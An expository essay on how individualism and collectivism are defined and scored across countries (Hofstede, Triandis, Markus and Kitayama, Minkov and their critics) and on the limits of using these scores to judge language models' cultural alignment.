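# Individualism and Collectivism as Yardsticks for Judging Language Models Across Cultures

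## What the terms mean and how countries are scored

Individualism and collectivism are two ways a society can arrange the relation between a person and the groups around them. In an individualist culture, people look after themselves and their immediate family, follow their own goals, and expect others to do the same. In a collectivist culture, people belong to lasting groups that support them and to which they owe loyalty and duties. Since about 1980, psychologists and management scholars have used this contrast to compare countries, usually by placing each one on a single scale from collectivist to individualist. Researchers place a whole society on such a scale, called a cultural dimension, by averaging many people's answers or behaviour.

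Researchers have recently begun putting questions from the individualism-collectivism scale to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They compare the answers with a country's score to judge whether a model suits the people who live there. The value of this comparison depends on what the score measures, and different researchers define collectivism differently. It can mean a country's average answers to questions about work, a habit of putting the family's goals before one's own, or a way of thinking about what a person is. A country or person that counts as collectivist under one definition may not under another.

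### Hofstede's national scores

The country scores come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe in 1965. Between 1967 and 1973, IBM staff around the world filled in more than 100,000 questionnaires about their jobs, and Hofstede found that the answers differed between countries in a few regular ways. In his book *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he turned those differences into scores for 40 countries. He later explained in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013) that he used what he calls matched samples, comparing people in the same seven occupational categories at subsidiaries of a single company so that the employer and type of job stayed constant while nationality varied.

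Individualism, in Hofstede's definition, describes a society with loose ties, where people look after themselves and their immediate family. Collectivism describes one in which people belong from birth to "strong, cohesive in-groups" that protect them for life in exchange for unquestioning loyalty. An in-group is the people to whom someone owes special loyalty, such as family, close friends or a work unit. Collectivism has no political meaning here, since it refers to the group and not to the state, as the course handout *Cultural Dimensions* notes. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's website, also distinguishes individualism from egoism and collectivism from closeness. A collectivist in this sense knows his or her place in life, which society determines.

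*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) lists the published scores of nine countries, which give an idea of how much countries vary. A high number in the middle column means the country is individualist. The right-hand column gives scores for a second dimension, power distance.

| Country | Individualism | Power distance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 40 |
| France | 71 | 68 |
| Germany | 67 | 35 |
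| South Africa | 65 | 49 |
| India | 48 | 77 |
| Japan | 46 | 54 |
| Brazil | 38 | 69 |
| China | 20 | 80 |
| Singapore | 20 | 74 |

These figures are less exact than they look. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, point out that the IBM employees were mostly well-educated, well-paid, male office workers, and that IBM had not designed its questionnaire to compare national values. Hofstede chose the useful questions afterwards. Some samples were also tiny. The original score for the Arabic-speaking region rests on 79 respondents from the first survey round and 62 from the second, spread over seven countries.

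More than one set of "Hofstede scores" is also in use. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that works with Hofstede's framework, replaced its old figures with ones from a 2017 study by Michael Minkov and colleagues, and its *Frequently asked questions* address the resulting significant drop in the American individualism score. Countries stay in broadly the same order after such changes. Over 37 countries, Hofstede's scores correlate at between 0.70 and 0.79 with four other measures, including Minkov's, according to the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism* (a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement). But a single country's score can change a lot, so anyone who compares a model with "the" American score needs to say which one.

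### Power distance and the other four dimensions

Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal. A country where a few people hold great power and everyone else resents it does not get a high score for that inequality, because a high score requires acceptance. *Hofstede's cultural attitudes research cultural dimensions* describes this acceptance as followers endorsing the inequality as much as leaders do. The score measures how people see the distribution of power in their society, rather than how power is actually distributed.

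Power distance is easy to confuse with collectivism because both can keep someone quiet. An employee who lets the boss's mistake pass may be deferring to rank, which reflects power distance, or sparing the group a quarrel, which reflects collectivism. Country scores do little to separate the two. In the table above, individualism and power distance correlate at about −0.75, so the individualist countries mostly also have low power distance. France is the clear exception, with high scores on both. Nine countries are too few to prove anything general, but the overlap makes it hard to attribute a national habit to collectivism in particular.

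Hofstede's 1980 book had two further dimensions. Uncertainty avoidance is how far people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. Masculinity is how sharply a society separates emotional gender roles, expecting men to be tough and women to be tender. Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence. Long-term orientation is how far a society favours thrift and preparing for a changing future over respecting the past as a moral guide. Indulgence is how freely people may act on their desire to enjoy life. None of the six dimensions was meant to measure tightness, which is how strong a society's norms are and how strictly it punishes people who break them. Uncertainty avoidance comes closest. *The 6D model of national culture* says this dimension has nothing to do with following rules, but one of the four questions behind its current score is whether employees should ever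 break their organisation's rules.

### Triandis and the in-group

Harry Triandis, a Greek-born psychologist at the University of Illinois, gave more attention to conflicts between a person's own goals and those of the in-group, which job surveys hardly cover. In his account, people in collectivist cultures tend to put the in-group's goals first, or no longer feel that the two are separate, while people in individualist cultures think it reasonable to put their own first. For example, a woman might have a job offer abroad while her parents want her to stay nearby. An individualist friend might ask what she wants. A collectivist friend might ask how her parents will manage, and might find it slightly odd to ask what she wants.

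In this account, people's duties to others depend on who belongs to their in-group. Someone who would give up a career for a parent may feel no duty to the neighbours. C. Harry Hui therefore designed an early questionnaire for measuring collectivism in individuals with separate questions about spouses, parents and children, other kin, neighbours, friends, and co-workers and classmates. Adding the answers gives a general score, but the sum can hide the differences that matter for behaviour. Collectivists may be more distant than individualists towards people outside the in-group, so a prediction that collectivists avoid conflict is incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

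### Independent and interdependent selves

*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) defines the difference by what people take a self to be. In the independent view, a person is a bounded whole with stable abilities, opinions and wishes, and their task is to discover and express these. In the interdependent view, a person is part of a web of relationships, and their main task is to fit in, fulfil obligations and keep relations in good order. They also have opinions and abilities, but regard them as tied to situations and secondary to that task. Markus and Kitayama considered the independent view typical of a large segment of American culture and of many Western European cultures. They found the interdependent view in Japan and other parts of Asia, and also in Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe.

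They use a sandwich to show how the two selves work. An American host asks his friend Tom what he would like in it, and Tom answers that he likes turkey. Both assume that Tom has preferences and should state them. A visitor from Japan, they suggest, would probably be bewildered for a moment by the same question and then say something like "I don't know". In his view, a host has a duty to know what his guest wants, and a good one would have remembered from last week that he prefers turkey to beef and made the sandwich without asking.

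Holding back in a disagreement therefore means something different in each case. To someone with an independent self, silence may look like weakness or a lack of honesty. Markus and Kitayama argue that adjusting to others takes considerable self-control and agency, directed at one's own wishes, and that blunt self-assertion can strike people in Japan as childish. They also qualify their contrast. Interdependent people attend closely to their in-group but much less to outsiders, and, citing Triandis, Markus and Kitayama suggest that this in-group may even be narrower than an independent person's. They add that the American pattern may fit White middle-class men best, that individuals vary within every culture, and that many artists, Japanese or American, would call themselves nonconformist.

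The theory has been enormously influential, but its record is mixed. Matsumoto, in *Culture and self*, reviewed the studies that Markus and Kitayama relied on and concluded that the evidence severely challenges the theory as an explanation of national differences. *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy* (2016) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on comparing North Americans with East Asians, and that questionnaires about the two selves often do not show the predicted pattern.

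Japan shows how much the accounts can differ. It is Markus and Kitayama's leading example of interdependence, yet it scores 46 on Hofstede's individualism scale, close to India's score and more than twice China's. Someone testing a chatbot on "collectivist" users would therefore get a different idea of Japan depending on which of the two they had read.

### From questionnaire answers to a score

Most tests of language models that use Hofstede's dimensions rely on his last questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), which researchers can download for free. It has 24 questions about values, four for each of the six dimensions, and six about the respondent's background. The individualism score uses four questions about an ideal job. Respondents rate how important each feature would be to them, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). The wording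 below comes from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), but the averages are invented.

| Item | Feature of the ideal job | Group's mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | have sufficient time for your personal or home life | 1.8 |
| 04 | have security of employment | 2.1 |
| 06 | do work that is interesting | 1.7 |
| 09 | have a job respected by your family and friends | 2.6 |

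With m for a group's mean answer to an item, the formula is:

**Individualism = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C**

A rating of 1 means most important, so the higher an item's mean, the less the group cares about it. This group cares more about free time than about job security, which gives 35 × (2.1 − 1.8) = 10.5. It cares much more about interesting work than about a job that impresses family and friends, which gives 35 × (2.6 − 1.7) = 31.5. The total is 42 before adding the constant C.

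The formula subtracts one mean from another because some groups call almost everything important while others rarely give the top rating. If every mean in the table fell by 0.3, both differences would stay the same and so would the score. The score therefore reflects a group's relative priorities. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes the weights, here 35, as a way to bring raw answers onto an index from 0 to 100. The formula does not guarantee that range. The total before C could in principle lie anywhere between −280 and 280, and the *Dimension data matrix* on Hofstede's website notes that some replications have produced scores outside 0 to 100. The weight also makes the score sensitive to small changes, since a shift of 0.1 in the mean for one item moves the score by 3.5 points.

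C is a number the researcher chooses, either to bring scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's old data (*CulFiT*, 2025). Suppose a second group has means of 2.2 for item 01, 1.8 for item 04, 2.0 for item 06 and 1.9 for item 09. Its total before the constant is −14 − 3.5 = −17.5. With C at 40 the two groups score 82 and 22.5, and with C at 20 they score 62 and 2.5, so the gap is 59.5 points either way. The gap between two groups scored together is therefore meaningful, but the level of either score is not until somebody fixes C. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) notes that nobody has published the constants behind the reference countries' scores, which leaves the distance between a new score and a published one undetermined.

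Even if the constant were known, not every comparison would be fair. According to Asseri and Asseri, the VSM manual allows comparisons only between samples that match in everything except nationality, and rules out comparing new scores with the published ones. Two researchers gave an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 Arab students at a university in Sharjah, compared the results with Hofstede's figures for Arab IBM employees from around 1970, and reported being surprised that the two differed. Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable and that agreement would have been the surprising result. He considered it more or less valid to compare the students with each other, for instance Egyptians with Syrians.

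The questions have also changed. Most published country scores are based on the IBM survey, which measured individualism with six questions. The current scale has four, and Gerlach and Eriksson found that they bear little resemblance to the original six. Their data from 57 countries also raised doubts about the newer scale's reliability.

It is worth reading the four items again with the definitions in mind. None concerns loyalty, duties to relatives or disagreement. A wish for more time at home counts towards individualism, though a devoted son or daughter might well have it. The one question in the VSM 2013 about contradicting anybody is item 20, on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher, and it belongs to power distance:

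**Power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C**

The other items cover how important it is to be consulted by one's boss (07) and to have a boss one can respect (02), and whether firms should avoid giving a subordinate two bosses (23). On item 20, a 5 means "always", so more fear raises the score. This formula would be more useful than the one for individualism for studying who speaks up at work.

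### Countries and persons

These calculations use group means, so a country's score describes the country rather than any one person in it. *Are Individual-Level and Country-Level Value Structures Different?* (2010) notes that Hofstede identified his four original dimensions by comparing countries and did not find matching ones among individuals. The two levels can differ because countries where people on average value interesting work may also be those where people value free time, while within each country different people hold the two values. The VSM 2013 therefore yields no individualism score for a single person. To keep the levels apart, Triandis and colleagues proposed separate terms for individuals in 1985, calling people with collectivist leanings allocentric and people with individualist leanings idiocentric. Both types live everywhere, and by one rough estimate only about 60 per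 cent of people in collectivist cultures are allocentric.

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a relation that holds between group averages. An invented example shows how wrong such an inference can be. Nine people in three countries rate their sense of duty towards their work group from 0 to 10, and an observer counts how often each person openly disagrees with a colleague in a month. Each cell gives the duty rating first, then the number of disagreements.

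| Country | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 3, 7 |
| B | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 7, 6 | 6, 5 |
| C | 8, 2 | 9, 3 | 10, 4 | 9, 3 |

In the column of averages, every three extra points of duty come with two fewer disagreements. Within each country's row the relation reverses, and each extra point of duty comes with one more disagreement. Perhaps people who care about the group are more likely to point out its mistakes, while something else about country C, such as stern managers, makes everyone there disagree less often. The most dutiful person in C disagrees more than anyone else there, though the averages alone would suggest that this person disagrees least. Pooling all nine people does not reveal the pattern within countries, because the correlation is still strongly negative, at about −0.7.

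The averages have some use. If all we know about a stranger is that she comes from C, three disagreements a month is a better guess than seven. But the averages don't show which people in C disagree, or whether duty has anything to do with it. In real data, people in one country differ far more than they do in these rows, so even the guess about the stranger is often poor.

### Putting the questions to a machine

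A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. The user supplies a prompt, a text that may contain a question, background and instructions, and the model generates a reply. Changing the wording or language of the prompt can change the reply. Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's answers resemble those common in a given society; *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) assessed it with the VSM 2013. Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country; *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) examines its effects. One prompt in Asseri and Asseri's study begins "Imagine you are a young female from Saudi Arabia" and then asks for an answer from that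 cultural background.

*CulFiT* measures alignment by taking the gap between the model's score and Hofstede's on each of the six dimensions, squaring the gaps, adding them up and taking the square root. A model ten points off on every dimension would be about 24 points from the country. Each gap includes one of the constants, so a researcher who chose other values could bring the model closer to Japan or push it further away without changing any of its answers. The rule about matched samples is even harder to satisfy, since a model has no age, occupation or nationality to match with anyone's. Asseri and Asseri avoid the problem with the constants by comparing a model only with itself. They gave it 12 Saudi and 12 American personas with the same combinations of age and gender, measured the gap between the two sets of answers, and compared it with the gap between the two countries' published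 scores. They treat the published gap as a rough benchmark, not a target, because the figures behind it come from different respondents, years and versions of the survey.

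## Three views of what the scale can be used for

Culture researchers disagree about whether a published gap between two countries' scores is a good benchmark. Hofstede and his former collaborator Michael Minkov defended a single national scale as a sound way to compare societies. Triandis, and later Marilynn Brewer and Ya-Ru Chen, thought that "collectivism" covers several things that researchers should measure separately. Two accounting scholars, Brendan McSweeney and Rachel Baskerville, doubted that a country's score reveals much about how anyone there behaves. All of them were writing about people, but anyone who scores a chatbot against a country also takes a side in this disagreement.

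### The case for one national scale

Hofstede thought researchers should use a dimension such as individualism only as long as it helps to explain and predict behaviour. He did not believe that individualism exists in the way that rainfall does. In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) recalled that he used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" in large letters for each new class. He compared culture with force in physics, which nobody observes directly and which people infer from the movement of objects.

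Hofstede thought his dimensions had passed that test. The IBM survey's results might have reflected the company or the translation of its questionnaire. But in the early 1970s, while teaching at IMEDE, a business school in Lausanne, he put some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries. They worked for organisations unconnected with IBM and all answered in English, and the main differences between countries turned up again. His 1980 book also listed about 90 significant correlations between country scores and outside data, such as national income per head and the share of their budgets that rich countries spend on aid. The 2001 edition listed more than 400. These counts leave out correlations that researchers looked for and did not find, so the Lausanne result is probably the better evidence.

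Other researchers have since repeated the exercise many times. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2012), in *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions*, combined 451 studies with more than half a million respondents from 49 countries and regions. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, these replications matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, but the match weakened over time. This may be because the countries changed or because many of the later studies used different questionnaires. Gerlach and Eriksson also relay a concern that studies whose scores differed greatly from Hofstede's may have had more trouble getting published, which would make the match look better than it is. Taras and colleagues tried to include unpublished work but did not test for this bias. They published separate country scores for different decades to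 account for cultural change.

Hofstede did not think that change threatened the scale, because he expected countries to change together. If every country became more individualist by the same proportion, their order would stay the same, and so would every correlation with other data. *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* compares two birth cohorts from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries, and finds that societies had on average become more individualist but their relative positions had changed little. Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, are more sceptical. They report a worldwide shift towards individualism over 35 years, especially in places with dramatic economic and political change, such as China and the former Soviet republics. If they are right, an old score for China is riskier to use than one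 for a country that has seen less economic and political change.

Minkov kept the idea of a national scale but changed how he measured it. In *A revision of Hofstede’s model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) concluded that the original model "rests partly on faith", but that individualism-collectivism is a robust dimension when measured better. He used a 2015 survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, who resembled their national populations much more closely than IBM's staff did. *New developments in Hofstede’s Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) explains that he redefined collectivism as a set of tendencies that occur together in the same countries: pressing people to conform, prizing power and high status, and reserving privileges for insiders. Because this definition included hierarchy, Minkov stopped treating power distance as a separate dimension.

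The scale in *A revision of Hofstede’s individualism-collectivism dimension* (2017), by Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, has seven items, each with two opposed statements and a middle option. In one item, the individualist answer is that the respondent will argue with people of equal rank if necessary, even if it leads to conflict, and the collectivist answer is that they usually try to avoid conflicts. None of Hofstede's individualism questions was as close to the subject of open disagreement.

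The new scores mostly agree with Hofstede's, but they remove some oddities. Hofstede ranked India as more individualist than Greece or Argentina, and Hungary as the most individualist country in Europe after the United Kingdom. In Minkov's ranking, these countries are near their neighbours. East Asia also moves to the middle of the scale or beyond. Japan, for example, scores 62 and the United States 60. So the main contrast is now between north-western Europe on one side and Africa, the Middle East and South Asia on the other. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, built another index for 102 countries and territories and came to a similar conclusion, that Hofstede's scores make English-speaking countries look too individualist and East Asian ones too collectivist, by enough to bias research that relies on them.

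Minkov's items also have problems. Punctuality counts as individualist, supposedly because punctual people respect the interests of outsiders, but Minkov and colleagues themselves called this part of the measurement "not strongly convincing". The scores for 47 additional countries come from three different questions, about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The two sets of questions give slightly different results, with the Netherlands the most individualist country by the seven items and Sweden by the other three.

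Supporters of a national scale also point to its link with wealth. Minkov's scores correlate at 0.70 or more with national income per head, gender equality, innovation and freedom from corruption. The usual explanation is that where the state offers little help, people depend on relatives and friends when they fall ill or lose their work, and repay them with loyalty. Money and reliable institutions reduce that dependence. Akaliyski and colleagues find that individualism is higher where people have more of this kind of security, and that it is not associated with greater selfishness. The correlations do not show whether wealth or individualism came first, as Hofstede himself stressed, and Taras and Steel think that in China economic growth produced the rise in individualism. But because the scale tracks wealth so closely, a developer may learn as much from it about how rich a country is as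 about how its people like to be spoken to.

People who test language models probably like the scale because it is practical. A model can answer Hofstede's questionnaire hundreds of times in an afternoon, the country scores are already published, and testers don't need to interview anyone.

The VSM 2013 has a much weaker record than Minkov's newer scale. Gerlach and Eriksson had data on its individualism questions from 22,863 people, mostly students. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items of a scale vary together, was 0.04, far below the common minimum of 0.70. The new country scores correlated at only 0.23 with Hofstede's. According to *Comparative culturology and cross-cultural psychology*, a national dimension can be a bundle of features that together explain differences between nations, without a single underlying factor making all the items vary together. That might excuse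 the low alpha, but the new scores still can't stand in for Hofstede's when the two correlate so weakly.

### The case for splitting collectivism

Two people can be equally devoted to their groups and still behave differently in them. Triandis therefore distinguished horizontal patterns, in which people see one another as equals, from vertical ones, in which they accept or seek differences in rank. Combining this distinction with individualism and collectivism gives four types. The sample items below come from a questionnaire that he and the psychologist Michele Gelfand published in 1998, in which respondents rate how well each statement describes them.

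| Type | Outlook | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Be independent, without standing above others | "I'd rather depend on myself than others." |
| Vertical individualism | Be independent and outdo others | "It is important that I do my job better than others." |
| Horizontal collectivism | Share and cooperate with the group as equals | "If a coworker gets a prize, I would feel proud." |
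| Vertical collectivism | Serve the group and accept its authority | "It is important to me that I respect the decisions made by my groups." |

Suppose a team is about to adopt a plan with a mistake in it. Someone high in horizontal collectivism might well point out the mistake, because the whole team will suffer from it and everyone's opinion counts equally. Someone high in vertical collectivism might keep quiet once the leader has decided. A single collectivism score would rate them the same, because both care about the team more than about themselves.

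This conflicts with Minkov's revision, which puts hierarchy inside collectivism. On his scale, "I like to tell people what to do and be their boss" is a collectivist answer. He reasons that in collectivist societies power brings a better life and more privileges, including for one's in-group. Komisarof and Akaliyski object that the item does not mention the in-group, and that someone could want power and fame for purely personal ends. On Triandis's scheme, a person who wants to outdo everyone else is a vertical individualist, so the same ambition counts as individualist on his questionnaire and collectivist on Minkov's.

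Both sides have data. Across countries, conformity and hierarchy tend to go together, and Minkov found no separate horizontal and vertical dimensions. When Minkov and colleagues analysed 14 of his items across countries, the answers fell into two groups, one of which was individualism-collectivism. But among individual Americans, the same items fell into four groups, none of which matched either national dimension. *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?* examines the more basic question of whether individualism and collectivism are opposites or whether someone can be high in both. The answer depends partly on whether countries or individuals are being compared. A single scale from collectivist to individualist may therefore be good enough for ranking countries but describe the people in them poorly.

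Researchers can also use the four types to ask about a person's surroundings. Gallyamova and Grigoryev built a measure on Triandis's scheme in which people assess the culture of their community. Researchers can then distinguish someone who defers to authority from someone who lives among people who do, which matters when studying the culture a newcomer or a chatbot would have to fit into.

Brewer and Chen found a different ambiguity, in the word "group". Their paper *Where (Who) Are Collectives in Collectivism?* (2007) separates relational collectivism, which consists of ties to particular people, from group collectivism, which is attachment to a larger category such as a nation, a company or a university. Someone who lends her savings to a cousin or a close friend's brother is acting on personal ties, while someone who trusts a stranger because they went to the same university is acting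 on attachment to a category. Brewer and Chen argued that East Asian collectivism is mostly relational, and that Americans, who count as individualists on most scales, often have strong attachments to large groups. They also distinguished how people define themselves from what they value and from who they believe can get things done. A questionnaire that mixes all of these can give middling scores to people who have little in common.

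How collectivist Japan looks depends heavily on which groups are considered. Komisarof and Akaliyski, who disagree with each other about how collectivist the country is, describe both readings. The extended family has become less important there, which suggests individualism. But companies and student clubs often demand strong loyalty and conformity, which suggests a good deal of collectivism if they count as in-groups. Researchers first have to decide which groups the scale is about, and better sampling would not settle that question.

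Closeness to a group need not involve trust, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* describes a study in which people read about an eager coworker who offers to look over an important project, and wrote down what might happen next. In China, 38 per cent of the answers showed suspicion, for example that the coworker would secretly throw away some of the pages, compared with 16 per cent in the United States. Yet the Chinese participants saw their coworkers as more like family than the Americans did. Such findings have led psychologists to rethink what collectivism is, and some now define it as duty. Someone who designs a chatbot to be warm and trusting towards "collectivist" users may have misunderstood what these users expect from the people around them.

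*Ecological and Psychosocial Uniqueness of Collectivist Practices Versus Mindsets* (2026), in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argues that researchers usually treat collectivist practices and mindsets as "inseparable twins" although the two have distinct connections. Living in an extended family is a collectivist practice, while preferring "us" over "them" is a collectivist mindset. For example, a couple might live with his parents because rents are high, but long for a flat of their own. Their neighbour might live alone and be fiercely loyal to her relatives. The couple would count as collectivist in a survey of households, and the neighbour would in a survey of attitudes.

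Most questionnaires about culture leave practices out. Taras and Steel reviewed 136 instruments for measuring culture and found that nearly all had questions about values. GLOBE, a large international project on leadership and culture, has separate scales for values and practices, but many of its practice items are about norms, such as whether people in a society think it worse for a boy to fail in school than for a girl. The Global Collectivism Index, which Brett Pelham and colleagues published in 2022, scores about 188 countries largely on what people do, including their living arrangements, how many children they have, and how often they marry and divorce. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that Japan and the United States score the same on it.

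Latin America is probably the best example of what a single scale can miss. According to *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* (2022), societies there emphasise collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asian societies do, and most forms of the independent self at least as strongly as Western societies do. A Mexican user might put family first and also expect people to state their opinions plainly, so it would be a mistake to infer an indirect style of speech from the user's collectivist values.

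The drawback of splitting collectivism is that each part needs its own measure, tested in many countries. Pelham's index covers practices, but relational and group collectivism, as Brewer and Chen define them, have no table of country scores as widely used as Hofstede's or Minkov's. A researcher who wants to compare a chatbot with people in Peru and Indonesia can quickly find national individualism scores for both countries, but would probably have to run a survey first to make the comparison on relational and group collectivism.

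### The case against judging conduct by country scores

Hofstede's IBM study compared people in the same occupations at the same company and concluded that the remaining differences must come from national culture. In a 2002 article subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis", McSweeney argued that this follows only if IBM's staff had the same company culture and the same occupational culture everywhere, and if the national culture of a few IBM employees was that of the whole country. He thought Hofstede had assumed these things without showing them. He also objected to treating national culture as the cause of what people do, when other influences, cultural and otherwise, could explain the same behaviour.

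Some details of the study support him. In 1980, Hofstede included a country only if it had at least eight respondents in each of at least four of the seven occupational categories, so in principle 32 people could have represented a nation. The samples were also not equally typical of their countries. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that a middle-class employee was close to the average person in France but belonged to roughly the top 5 per cent in India.

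In *Hofstede Never Studied Culture* (2003), Baskerville objected to scoring national cultures at all. She argued that this treats a nation as if it had one unchanging culture, ignores the variety within it, and reduces what remains to a few numbers. Many borders also do not follow cultural lines. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience, and a single Nigerian score averages over peoples with separate languages and histories. By 2003, anthropologists had largely given up the idea of a uniform national culture. McSweeney complained in *Collective cultural mind programming* (2016) that management scholars had brought it back.

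Hofstede answered most of these criticisms. He agreed that nations are not the best units for studying cultures, but said they are usually the only ones with data and are "better than nothing". He argued that a single company was enough because he wanted to measure differences between countries and did not need to describe any culture as a whole. Any set of equivalent samples would do, he said, and IBM's were unusually well matched. He accused McSweeney of ignoring the outside data that agreed with the scores, although these data filled most of the 1980 book. He also denied ever treating culture as the only cause. He wrote that in many practical cases it is redundant, and economic, political or institutional factors explain more.

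These are good answers to the claim that the country differences are an illusion. They give less support for using the scores to judge what a person or a machine should do in a particular conversation. Hofstede himself was uneasy about such uses, and wrote that his supporters at times worried him more than his critics did.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from researchers who work with Hofstede's own framework. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies and found that about 16 to 21 per cent of the variation in Hofstede's four original dimensions was between countries, and the rest was within them. Occupation explained more of the variation in individualism than country did, and about half of the variation in power distance, although the researchers sorted people into only seven occupational groups and 32 countries or regions. They conclude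 that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more of these work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

Even these figures make countries look more uniform than they are, because each data point was the average of a whole sample, which smooths out individual differences. Hofstede himself estimated that country explains 4.2 per cent of the variation in single answers to the IBM questions. Some of the rest is noise, since people misread questions or tick boxes without much thought.

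Hofstede's claims about countries and McSweeney's about individuals can both be correct, because a national scale can be reliable even if country explains only 4.2 per cent of the variance in people's answers to a question. If the answers follow a bell curve and a researcher surveys 400 people in each country, individual differences largely cancel out in the averages, and about 95 per cent of the variation between the national averages reflects real differences between countries. But if one person comes from a country one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, here among countries) above the international mean and another from a country one standard deviation below it, the person from the higher-scoring country gives the higher answer only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

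Taras and colleagues also looked for the groupings that best fit the data, without assuming that these would be countries. For individualism they found four, which differed mainly in personal and national wealth, and poorer people were more collectivist. Countries still matter, since national wealth is one of the differences. But the finding suggests that much of what one might infer from a score about the average Indian would not hold for a well-paid engineer in Bangalore, who is also more likely than a farmer to be using a chatbot in English.

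Taras and Steel criticize Hofstede, but they don't think that moving from groups to individuals is a serious mistake. They call the fear of this "ecological fallacy" exaggerated, and say that analyses of groups and individuals usually give similar results. They are more worried about calling every difference in values cultural. They asked 36 leading scholars of cross-cultural management how far culture determines each of 27 value dimensions. Close to 80 per cent replied, and they rated most of the dimensions, including most facets of individualism-collectivism, as little affected by culture. This is only expert opinion, but the experts use such scales in their work.

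Critics of this kind prefer local accounts to scores, because local accounts describe what an action means to the people involved in a particular setting. Weak public welfare shows why this might be necessary. Minkov and colleagues count the relatively weak American welfare system as a sign of lower individualism, because in much of the world people without state support depend on their families and owe them loyalty. Many American conservatives would say that it reflects the individualist belief that people should look after themselves and keep what they earn. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that anyone who gives an institution the same meaning everywhere risks missing what it means to the people who live with it. Similarly, silence in a meeting might express respect, boredom, fear of the boss, or a plan to raise the matter privately afterwards, and an observer can't tell which from a country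 score.

Local accounts are slow to produce and hard to compare. A careful study of how nurses in one Manila hospital correct doctors provides little information about teachers in the same city, let alone nurses in Lagos. A company whose chatbot has users in a hundred countries cannot commission such a study for every situation, so Hofstede's "better than nothing" argument is somewhat persuasive. It is less so if the score leads the company to treat people in ways they dislike, since using no score might then be better.

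### Where the views part

A user in Japan might ask a chatbot to check a report before it goes to her manager. If she has misread a figure that her main conclusion depends on, the chatbot could tell her outright or only suggest that she look at the figure again.

Researchers disagree about what they would need to know to judge how individualist Japan is. Minkov would use the average score of a representative sample on a scale that also tracks wealth and institutions, and by his figures Japan is about as individualist as the United States. Brewer and Chen would ask whether the scale was about personal ties or large groups. Baskerville would not expect any number to help. Evidence can help with part of this disagreement, since researchers can compare scales by how well they predict other things. More data will not decide which groups count as in-groups, because that is a matter of definition.

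Hofstede, Triandis and McSweeney disagree less about predicting behaviour than their tone suggests. All three reject the idea that a country's score reveals what a given person will do, but they differ on what other information to use. To predict what an employee will do, Triandis would want to know whether she and her manager treat each other as equals. Taras and colleagues would ask about her occupation and income. McSweeney would look at the firm, and at what happened to the last person who sent up a report with a mistake in it. A country score is worth using here only if it still improves the prediction once these things are known.

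None of the three positions transfers easily to language models. Hofstede defended his scores on the grounds that they correlate with other facts about countries, such as wealth. A model's questionnaire answers may not correlate with anything else it does, so a model that scores like Japan on the VSM 2013 might still correct errors as bluntly as some Americans do. Splitting collectivism doesn't remove the difficulty. A model has no cousins or coworkers, so it is unclear what is being measured when it agrees that it would feel proud of a coworker's prize. The critics' preferred method carries over best, because an observer can study a chatbot's replies in one setting and ask the people there how they interpret them, though the results may apply only to that setting.

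Developers cannot determine from a scale how a chatbot ought to behave. Hofstede's scores describe what people value on average, and a developer who uses them as a target must also assume that a chatbot should behave like the average person in the user's country. A user in Japan may never contradict her manager and still want software to tell her plainly when a figure is wrong, because the software is not a colleague and nobody loses face. Or she may find such bluntness unpleasant even from a machine. Her country's score was never designed to distinguish these two cases, and the simplest way to find out which applies is to ask her.

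## Why the questionnaires often miss the expected differences

Since the 1980s, psychologists have given East Asians and North Americans questionnaires about duty, harmony and independence, but the answers often don't show the difference most of the researchers expected. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), an essay by the psychologist Thomas Talhelm and three colleagues on Springer Nature's Research Communities, calls this an insider secret. About twenty years ago, when Talhelm was a research assistant at the University of Michigan, leading cultural psychologists told him that collectivism scales "don't work" and that he shouldn't use them. The essay cites two studies that asked people in China and the United States how much they valued independence. One found no difference, and in the other the Chinese participants valued it more.

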